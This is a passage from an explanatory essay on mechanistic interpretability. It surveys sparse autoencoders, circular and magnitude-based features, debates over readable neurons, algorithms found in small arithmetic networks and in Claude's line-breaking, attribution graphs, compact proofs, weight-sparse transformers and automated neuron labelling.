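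The loss does not measure whether people can understand the directions, so sparse directions may not be readable, although researchers hope they will be. Suppose that a network represents *red* and *square* along perpendicular directions, and that red squares are common. With separate entries for the two properties, a red square needs a total strength of 2. A single entry halfway between them needs only √2, about 1.41. Training can therefore produce an entry for red squares even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

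In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found a related fault they call absorption. An entry that seems to detect words starting with S may fail to activate on one such word because a more specific entry for that word already includes the information. The short, natural label "starts with S" is therefore wrong for that word.

### The unexplained remainder

An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark call the part it misses "dark matter" in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), and this part can affect the model's output a great deal. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million entries, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that reconstructions in the small model GPT-2 disturbed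 its predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of the same size, so the missing part is not just harmless noise.

The part of an activation that the SAE leaves unexplained is causally influential, and the dictionary doesn't describe it, but it could still consist of things that can be described. Take an activation of length 1 that lies exactly along a dictionary direction. If the SAE gives that entry strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength is 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the activation unexplained even though that tenth points in a direction the dictionary already has.

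Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the remainder and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its size. The part they could not predict linearly seemed to contain fewer features that the SAE had missed, but it still harmed the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its size. Larger SAEs reconstructed mostly the same passages poorly as smaller ones did. Those passages may contain something that doesn't break up into sparse directions, or the SAE's encoder may make the same mistakes on them each time. In either case, the missing part could still have a short description of some other kind.

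Two SAEs trained on the same network can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that they shared only about 30 per cent of their features. If the network had one correct list of features and the method recovered it, the overlap should have been close to complete. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the dictionaries of other SAEs and found that a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Someone might reasonably use either level of description, so the difficulty is that the network has too many descriptions and the method gives no way to choose between them.

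Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They then used a standard automated test, in which a language model labels each entry and the label is scored on how well it predicts where the entry is active. In many settings, entries from random models scored about as well as entries from trained ones. A random network still gives each word its own embedding, so an SAE can find entries that respond to particular words, and these are easy to label. A readable entry may therefore reflect structure in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract each entry is.

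### Circles and magnitudes

An SAE also assumes that a feature is a direction, with a longer arrow meaning more of the feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They grouped SAE entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt activations from each group, and found that the days of the week lay around a circle. If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, an idealised version puts day k at

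(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Adding two days is then a rotation of about 103 degrees, and going past Sunday leads back to Monday without a special rule. The months formed a similar circle. When the researchers changed the position on the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, the answers changed accordingly, so the models use the circle to produce their answers.

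The two coordinates can't be separate features, because each limits the values the other can take. But the circle has a one-line description: the angle represents the day. Someone who labelled SAE entries one at a time might get seven correct day names and still miss their order, which is what the arithmetic depends on. (Anthropic found a more complicated curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represents how many characters a line of text already contains.)

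Magnitude-based codes depart further from directions. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running activation, to repeat the sequences they had read. The smallest networks stored the item at each position at its own scale, much as decimal notation does. The digits 3, 1 and 4 fit into the single number

3 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 3.14

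To recover the digits, we read off the largest part, 3, subtract it, multiply the rest by ten and repeat. No linear probe can read the second digit, because a linear probe's output can't change direction as the number grows, while the second digit rises to 9 and then returns to 0. Csordás and colleagues found the code by learning the scale for each position and using it to replace individual items. Larger networks learned linear representations for the same task, so this is evidence that networks *can* use magnitude-based codes, but not that language models commonly do. We can also describe the code briefly, as a procedure for unpacking a number.

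In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered an ordinary language model towards four different tasks, depending on the length at which the vector was added. One task was to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

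We therefore can't assume that a direction keeps one meaning at every length, or that adding two directions combines their meanings. But Hewitt trained these vectors to have these effects, and the three-unit network showed that a vector can control an output through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Hewitt anticipates the objection that the vectors are unnatural, sees no reason to regard SAE directions or averages of activations as more natural, and invites critics to define naturalness precisely. One possible definition would require that real inputs produce the change, although an average of activations might fail that test too. Even if the vectors are artificial, the experiment shows that a model's response to one step along a direction is poor evidence of its response to a longer step.

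### Are the neurons readable after all?

People turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed unreadable. Several groups challenged that premise in 2026. Their claim concerns the neurons in each layer's MLP, which expands the layer's activation into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result. In this work, a neuron is one entry in the longer list. When active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to a running total that passes from layer to layer.

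The nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so the axes of the longer list have a special role in the computation that the axes of the running total lack. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects something like superposition in the running total but not in the neurons. The running total needs compression much more, and Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

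Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs used the MLP's compressed output as the neuron baseline. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for the circuit, or set of components, that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Using the longer list of neuron activations instead of the compressed output made the circuits about 100 times smaller. An improved attribution method, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as linear around each input, closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

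To test a circuit, the researchers kept its neurons as they were and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Neuron circuits have no unexplained remainder, whereas the SAE circuits in the comparison could include the remainder as a component.

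A small circuit isn't necessarily readable. Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Automatic tracing found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, and the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, for ideas such as *Texas* and *say a capital*, and steering five of the six changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. So familiar words can describe part of the computation, and interventions support that description. But the researchers chose these 23 neurons for their descriptions, so we can infer little from them about how well people could describe the other 234.

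### What counts as one job?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to find some of the early evidence for polysemantic neurons, makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

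Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the difference can't all be due to one of them.

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both contain. If so, the neuron had a short description all along and researchers had tried the wrong words, much as they did when they probed the Othello network for "black" and "white".

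Cammarata explains most of the other apparent mixtures by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new responses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, but no single property defines everything the neuron responds to. We can still describe the neuron with a short list of its responses and how each developed from the last, though whether to count them as one function is partly a choice.

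Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices, including how many weak activations to count. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also attributed unrelated functions to this neuron because it only used the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, at least when strongly active. Cammarata says that a single score matters little and that early reviewers of the essay wanted a rough number.

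*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion study (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses a different criterion. It groups a neuron's activity into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This criterion comes closer to Davies's requirement of a common causal factor than a judgement about whether texts seem similar does.

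Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions must capture something beyond the examples they were based on.

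Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, paid more attention to what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though those inputs have little in common. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention "John".

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, which suggests that knowledge can be spread widely and still be readable piece by piece. In their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may be using knowledge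 that the selected neurons lack, or relying on correlations that the model ignores, as the probe for truth in Gemma seemed to do.

### Many readable parts

Many researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. A news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers can't yet explain even 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because naming a part is different from understanding how the parts work together. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

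The choice of texts could also affect the results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Knowledge without a ready description seems more likely to matter on such inputs than on ordinary prose, and a description that works on average could fail on them without changing the overall score much.

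Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B increased the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9 per cent. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts, and the study left one always-active block untouched. The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), included that block, and the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8 to 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced that share to 12 per cent.

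The same group then measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. These measurements don't test whether the neurons are readable. The group plans a separate labelling study to check the 90 per cent figure.

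Even if all 286,000 neurons had accurate ten-word descriptions, an account of what the largest Gemma 3 model does with a single token would run to almost three million words, without describing any connections between neurons. Specific tasks need far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for verb agreement, but Arora and colleagues say that even their reasonably comprehensive circuits contain too many for a person to interpret easily. They call for principled ways to group neurons, so that a description can refer to what a whole group does.

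## How much of a circuit can be rewritten as an algorithm?

An algorithm can describe what a group of neurons does together. In the best case, a few lines of mathematics replace many thousands of weights, and researchers can compare each step with the network's own activations. A small network that does addition comes closest to this.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind most language models, to add modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. The training data contained only 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training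 data, it could also add pairs that were not in it.

The network has more than 200,000 weights, but most of what they do fits a short formula. The network places each number a on several circles at once, at the angle wₖa, where

wₖ = 2πk/113

and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Later parts of the network add the angles for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

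cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each candidate answer c then gets a score of roughly

Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where the αₖ are constants. Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For the sum 100 + 50 on the circle for k = 14, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees, leaving out whole turns. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The identities give a cosine of −0.864 and a sine of −0.504 for the sum, which correspond to an angle of 210.3 degrees. The number 37 lies at the same angle, so its cosine in the score is 1. But 45 lies only 3.2 degrees away and gets 0.998, so this circle alone hardly separates the two answers. The other circles do separate them, and if all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

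The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores. That shows only that it describes the output well, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network follows the formula's steps. They found that 433 of the 512 MLP neurons closely follow a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the polynomials' values raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. The formula also implies that only ten directions in the neurons' activations matter, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

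In this network, 44 neurons share the frequency k = 14, and no neuron represents 37. A formula captures this code even though it is distributed across many neurons.

### A rival that gives the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and found that similar networks can add in another way. They changed the network's attention heads, which move information from one position in the input to another. How much a head takes from each position normally depends on the input, which gives the network an easy way to multiply. With these amounts held constant, the network still arranged numbers in circles, but it averaged the points for the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

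On an ordinary clock face, 10 and 3 lie at 300 and 90 degrees. The point halfway between them lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, half the angle of the right answer, 1. All pairs with that answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the line. The lines cut the disc into slices, hence "pizza". The score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

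The extra factor at the front is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both have the centre as their midpoint, so the midpoint can't be used to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network solves this problem by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another. It got 32.8 per cent of answers right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

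The clock and pizza formulas both give the highest score to the same answer, so researchers can distinguish them by the sizes of the scores but not by which answers are correct. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. A formula for the wrong algorithm can therefore fit quite well, and researchers with only one candidate could mistake it for the right one.

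Some networks used lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later proposed that the variants implement a single abstract algorithm.

Researchers can also miss a short formula by analysing a network in the wrong coordinates. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a method much harder to interpret than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this apparent complexity came from using a tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from the zeroth. Since 2 and 6 are the second and third powers, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. This matches 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. In this order, multiplication becomes addition, and the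 network's representation is simple too. As with the Othello board, the short description used terms that earlier researchers hadn't tried.

### Counting characters along a curve

These networks were trained only on arithmetic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) looked for an algorithm in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that had learned from ordinary text to break lines at a fixed width. In their main example, lines can be up to 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space and a full stop, the word needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out the current count, the line width, the space left and the length of the next word.

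The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly. When the researchers moved an activation to the point on this curve for a different count, the model's prediction about the line break changed. Removing the six dimensions worsened the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't.

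A simplified version shows why the curve is useful. In it, a count of i characters sits at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and a line width of k sits at 2k degrees. An attention head compares the two with a dot product, cos(2(i − k)°), which is largest when the line is full. If the head first rotates the count by 16 degrees, the dot product is largest when eight characters are left, whatever the width. If both quantities were on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and a product of 2,100 could mean 42 characters out of 50 or 30 out of 70.

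Several of Haiku's attention heads perform such a rotation. In the model's activations, the vectors for a character count and the same line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's weights are applied, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A single head can't determine how much space is left, because in the simplified version a head tuned to 11 remaining characters responds identically to 5 and 17. Haiku resolves this ambiguity by adding the outputs of heads with different rotations. Near the end of the computation, the space left and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary that the researchers fitted to average activations ranked real line breaks above other positions 91 per cent of the time.

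The researchers also used their account to find a way to fool the model. Some of the counting heads respond to the characters @@, which mark positions in records of changes to code. Inserting @@ into ordinary prose interfered with these heads and disrupted the line break, even though it did not make the line longer. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and many of the disruptive ones were also associated with code.

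Ordinary words describe the quantities in this mechanism, such as the space left on the line, but not many of its parts. For example, the output of one early attention head varies roughly along a straight line, and only the sum of several heads bends into the curve for the count. We have no everyday word for what one of these heads contributes. The geometry describes it precisely all the same. (Whether the model can report its count is a separate question.)

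Ten features from a learned dictionary also describe the same curve, each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Gurnee and colleagues say this kind of description carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks one curve into many interacting pieces. But they probably wouldn't have found the curve without the features. They had started with probes and patching, and made no progress because they didn't know what to look for. For example, they hadn't thought to separate line width from character count. They add that the geometric approach is straightforward for a known quantity but much harder for a concept that nobody knows how to put on a scale, which is the case that matters most for knowledge without a description.

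They also don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of more than one token. A formula may also fit only part of the range of counts. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix explained 69 per cent of the variation in a language model's representation of counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent when the range went up to 300. Training the model to follow the helix raised the 69 per cent to 93 and left a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, whereas ordinary training on the task raised it only to 73 per cent but reduced the error to 4.6 characters.

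### Is a bag of rules a description?

It is less clear that language models use a single algorithm for ordinary arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that these models use a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. It helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours those ending in 8, and a third favours those from 140 to 160. None of these rules performs the subtraction, but only 158 satisfies all three.

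About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to perform each of the four basic arithmetic operations. Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of rule by looking at examples, and matched 91 per cent of these 3,200 neurons to at least one type. Deleting all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and usually lowered it less on other problems.

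In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and found an algorithm much closer to the clock. Each model represents a number by its position on a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 27 and 85, for example, the model combines 7 and 5 on the circle with period 10 to get 2, the last digit of the answer. The circle with period 100 gives 12, and the line narrows this to 112.

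To test this, they patched a fitted version of the first number's activation into a run on a different problem. The fit used only nine basic functions, but it raised the right answer's score about 86 per cent as much as the real activation did. For multiplying by 1.5, the figure was 66 per cent. On three of the six tasks, the fit did worse than nine principal components, so the models probably use other structure as well. The researchers also couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine two numbers' circles into the circles for the sum, and they note that Nanda and colleagues hadn't done so in the small network either.

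Both accounts could be true of the same neuron. Suppose a neuron computes cos(2π(s − 8)/10), where s is the answer, and is active only when the result exceeds 0.9. The result is 1 if s ends in 8 and 0.81 if s ends in 7 or 9, so the neuron is active only for answers that end in 8. It can be described either as a heuristic or as reading a value from a circle. The accounts differ on how much of the mechanism the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues think circular features are only part of it, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

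A long list of heuristics counts as a symbolic description, since each rule has a stated meaning and replaces thousands of weights. In GPT-J, one of the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, a neuron has 4,096 incoming weights. They modelled the input it receives on addition problems with a formula that has 27 adjustable numbers. The formulas for the 4,587 neurons they modelled still contain about 124,000 numbers in total, and they achieved about 75 per cent of the performance of the real values. "Add the two numbers" is far shorter and agrees with 98 per cent of Llama3.1-8B's answers to sums of numbers below 100, but it describes only the model's behaviour and predicts none of its mistakes.

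The list's inaccuracy is a bigger problem than its length. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the two overlapped by more than 60 per cent, so the rules are often only roughly right. The rules alone also don't explain the model's errors. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they promoted the right answer slightly less strongly. To predict a mistake, we would need to know how strongly each neuron acts, which a list of rules leaves out.

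The researchers could not clearly identify a pattern in the other 9 per cent of the neurons. These neurons affect the answer but lack a description, so they may be what this research is missing. This is weak evidence, though, because the neurons only failed to match a list of pattern types that people had drawn up by eye. Nikankin and colleagues warn that these types reflect human abstractions.

### Tracing one answer at a time

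*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for the steps behind a model's answer without first proposing an algorithm. The researchers train a dictionary of features to predict each MLP's output from the activations that go into it. They then replace the MLPs with these features to get a *replacement model*, whose parts are easier to read. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts, after the researchers had removed the easiest ones.

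For a single prompt, they make the match exact. Wherever the features fail to reproduce part of an MLP's output, they add an *error node* that supplies the missing part. They also fix the attention pattern, meaning how much each head takes from each position, at its values in the original run. Each feature's input is then a simple sum, in which an earlier feature contributes

its activation × the weight of its link to the later feature

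The features and contributions form an *attribution graph*. If a feature for Texas has activation 2 and a link of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to that feature. If an error node contributes another 0.4, the total is 1.4, and the graph leaves 29 per cent of it unexplained because nothing in the graph leads into an error node.

Error nodes guarantee that the graph's output matches the model's, so a matching output isn't evidence that the steps are right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions, which mostly agree. Anthropic's companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), includes the best-known example. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph shows features for Texas between the prompt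 and the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step that one word describes fairly well. Arora and colleagues later found a similar step in the neurons of Llama.

In the companion study, the researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even these successful graphs leave a lot out. The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of links. Pruning removes about nine in ten of the nodes and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain. People then group similar features by hand to get a diagram with a few labelled boxes.

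Because the graph holds the attention pattern fixed, it shows what information moved between words but not why the attention heads moved it. In line breaking, the model compares the count with the width in this fixed step, so Gurnee and colleagues had to analyze the heads separately to find the comparison.

### What the unexplained part costs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much an explanation leaves out by using it in a mathematical proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. The explanation is that a single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and copies what it attends to into the output.

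Each proof guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Understanding the network makes the proof shorter, because the proof can cover many inputs at once. But the proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The table shows four of the 102 proof strategies tried. "Unexplained dimensions" are the numbers still needed to fully describe the network's behaviour, given the explanation.

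| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the network's main pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3 | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the preference for larger numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2 | 2¹³ |
| Simplify the attention calculation further | 2²¹ | 31.6 | 2¹² |

Separating the pathways makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the guarantee a lot for a small reduction in length. The guarantee falls, even though the networks are as accurate as before, because the short explanation ignores many small deviations and the proof can't rule out that they all reduce accuracy together.

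Suppose a calculation contains 100 independent errors, each either +1 or −1. Their sum usually has a magnitude of around 10, but without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues call such errors "structureless" and speculate that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation of why they don't build up from layer to layer.

If so, part of a network's computation is incompressible, but it counts as knowledge only if it carries information that the network uses. In the network that adds modulo 113, deleting everything outside the five frequencies from the final scores cut the loss by 70 per cent, so those leftovers were not helping. Leftovers in a large model may be different, because they also contain whatever researchers have not understood. A proof does not distinguish between these two kinds of leftovers. *Evaluating Explanations*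 (2025) recommends these proofs as a general test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, but they have so far worked only on very small networks.

### Programs and sparse networks

A stricter test of an explanation is to turn it into a program and run the program instead of the network. Gross and colleagues cite work by Michaud and colleagues that did this automatically for recurrent networks with only two hidden dimensions. For large models, this is still mostly a goal. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes translating neural representations into executable rules as part of an emerging field.

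In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks that would be easier to translate into algorithms. During training on Python code, they forced most weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense network with the same loss on its training task.

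One circuit determines whether quoted text is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine links. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it selects the matching mark. This procedure is very close to a program. Keeping only this circuit preserves performance on the task, and deleting it severely harms it.

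Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list, and the researchers used its description to predict a failure. The circuit computes the average number of opening brackets per token and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens scores 0.2, and a flat list of the same length with one scores 0.1. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets, its score falls to 0.1 and the circuit should misclassify it as flat. The model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

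*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large share of the remaining weights in such networks could be explained individually, which was not true of a dense model tested for comparison. These results suggest that a complicated mechanism doesn't imply a complicated task, since two networks with the same loss can differ greatly in how much description they need. But a description of the sparse network doesn't automatically apply to the dense one, and Gao and colleagues have only preliminary results from training a sparse network to mirror a dense one layer by layer.

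The approach also requires a lot of labor and computation. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand still took about a day of a researcher's time. Sparse networks are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect such networks to match the most capable models.

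### Several circuits for one network

Even a complete and accurate circuit may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, several passed the causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

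We should expect some of this from a network with redundant mechanisms. Suppose that a network contains both the left-hand and the right-hand mechanism for deciding whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, and outputs 1 if either of them does. Since the two always agree, deleting one doesn't change the output. A researcher who isolates either mechanism will find that it does the whole task, but would be wrong to call it the network's only algorithm. "The network runs both" is still a short and accurate description. Zhong and colleagues found a real case in which networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

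Non-uniqueness is more serious when the candidates conflict and no available test can tell them apart. The clock and the pizza looked alike until researchers compared the sizes of the scores, and they made that comparison only because they had both formulas. Méloux and colleagues could list all the rivals because their networks were tiny. In a large model, researchers who have found one circuit that works usually don't know how many others would work as well.

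## Are the words attached to internal states true of what those states do?

A circuit diagram is only as accurate as the labels on its boxes. An intervention supported the label "Texas" in the Dallas example, but nobody can run such tests by hand for millions of features, so most labels rest on weaker evidence.

### Labels for single features

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the labelling of neurons. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, one language model receives some text with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. A model then uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers score the explanation by comparing the predictions with the real activations.

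OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI's summary reports that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores rose with a larger explainer or when GPT-4 used counterexamples to revise its explanations. The low scores therefore partly reflect the labeller's limits, and don't show that the neurons had no description.

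A wrong label can also score well. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "hereby", and the test passages contain that word only in contracts. The label "legal language" might then score well, but it would fail on a wedding speech containing "hereby". *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* reported a real case in 2021. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in BERT. They often found one, but the theme changed when they searched a different dataset. They attributed this partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of English. The direction might have no single meaning, or it might have a broader one that covers both themes, as Cammarata now believes of the neuron for cat faces and car fronts.

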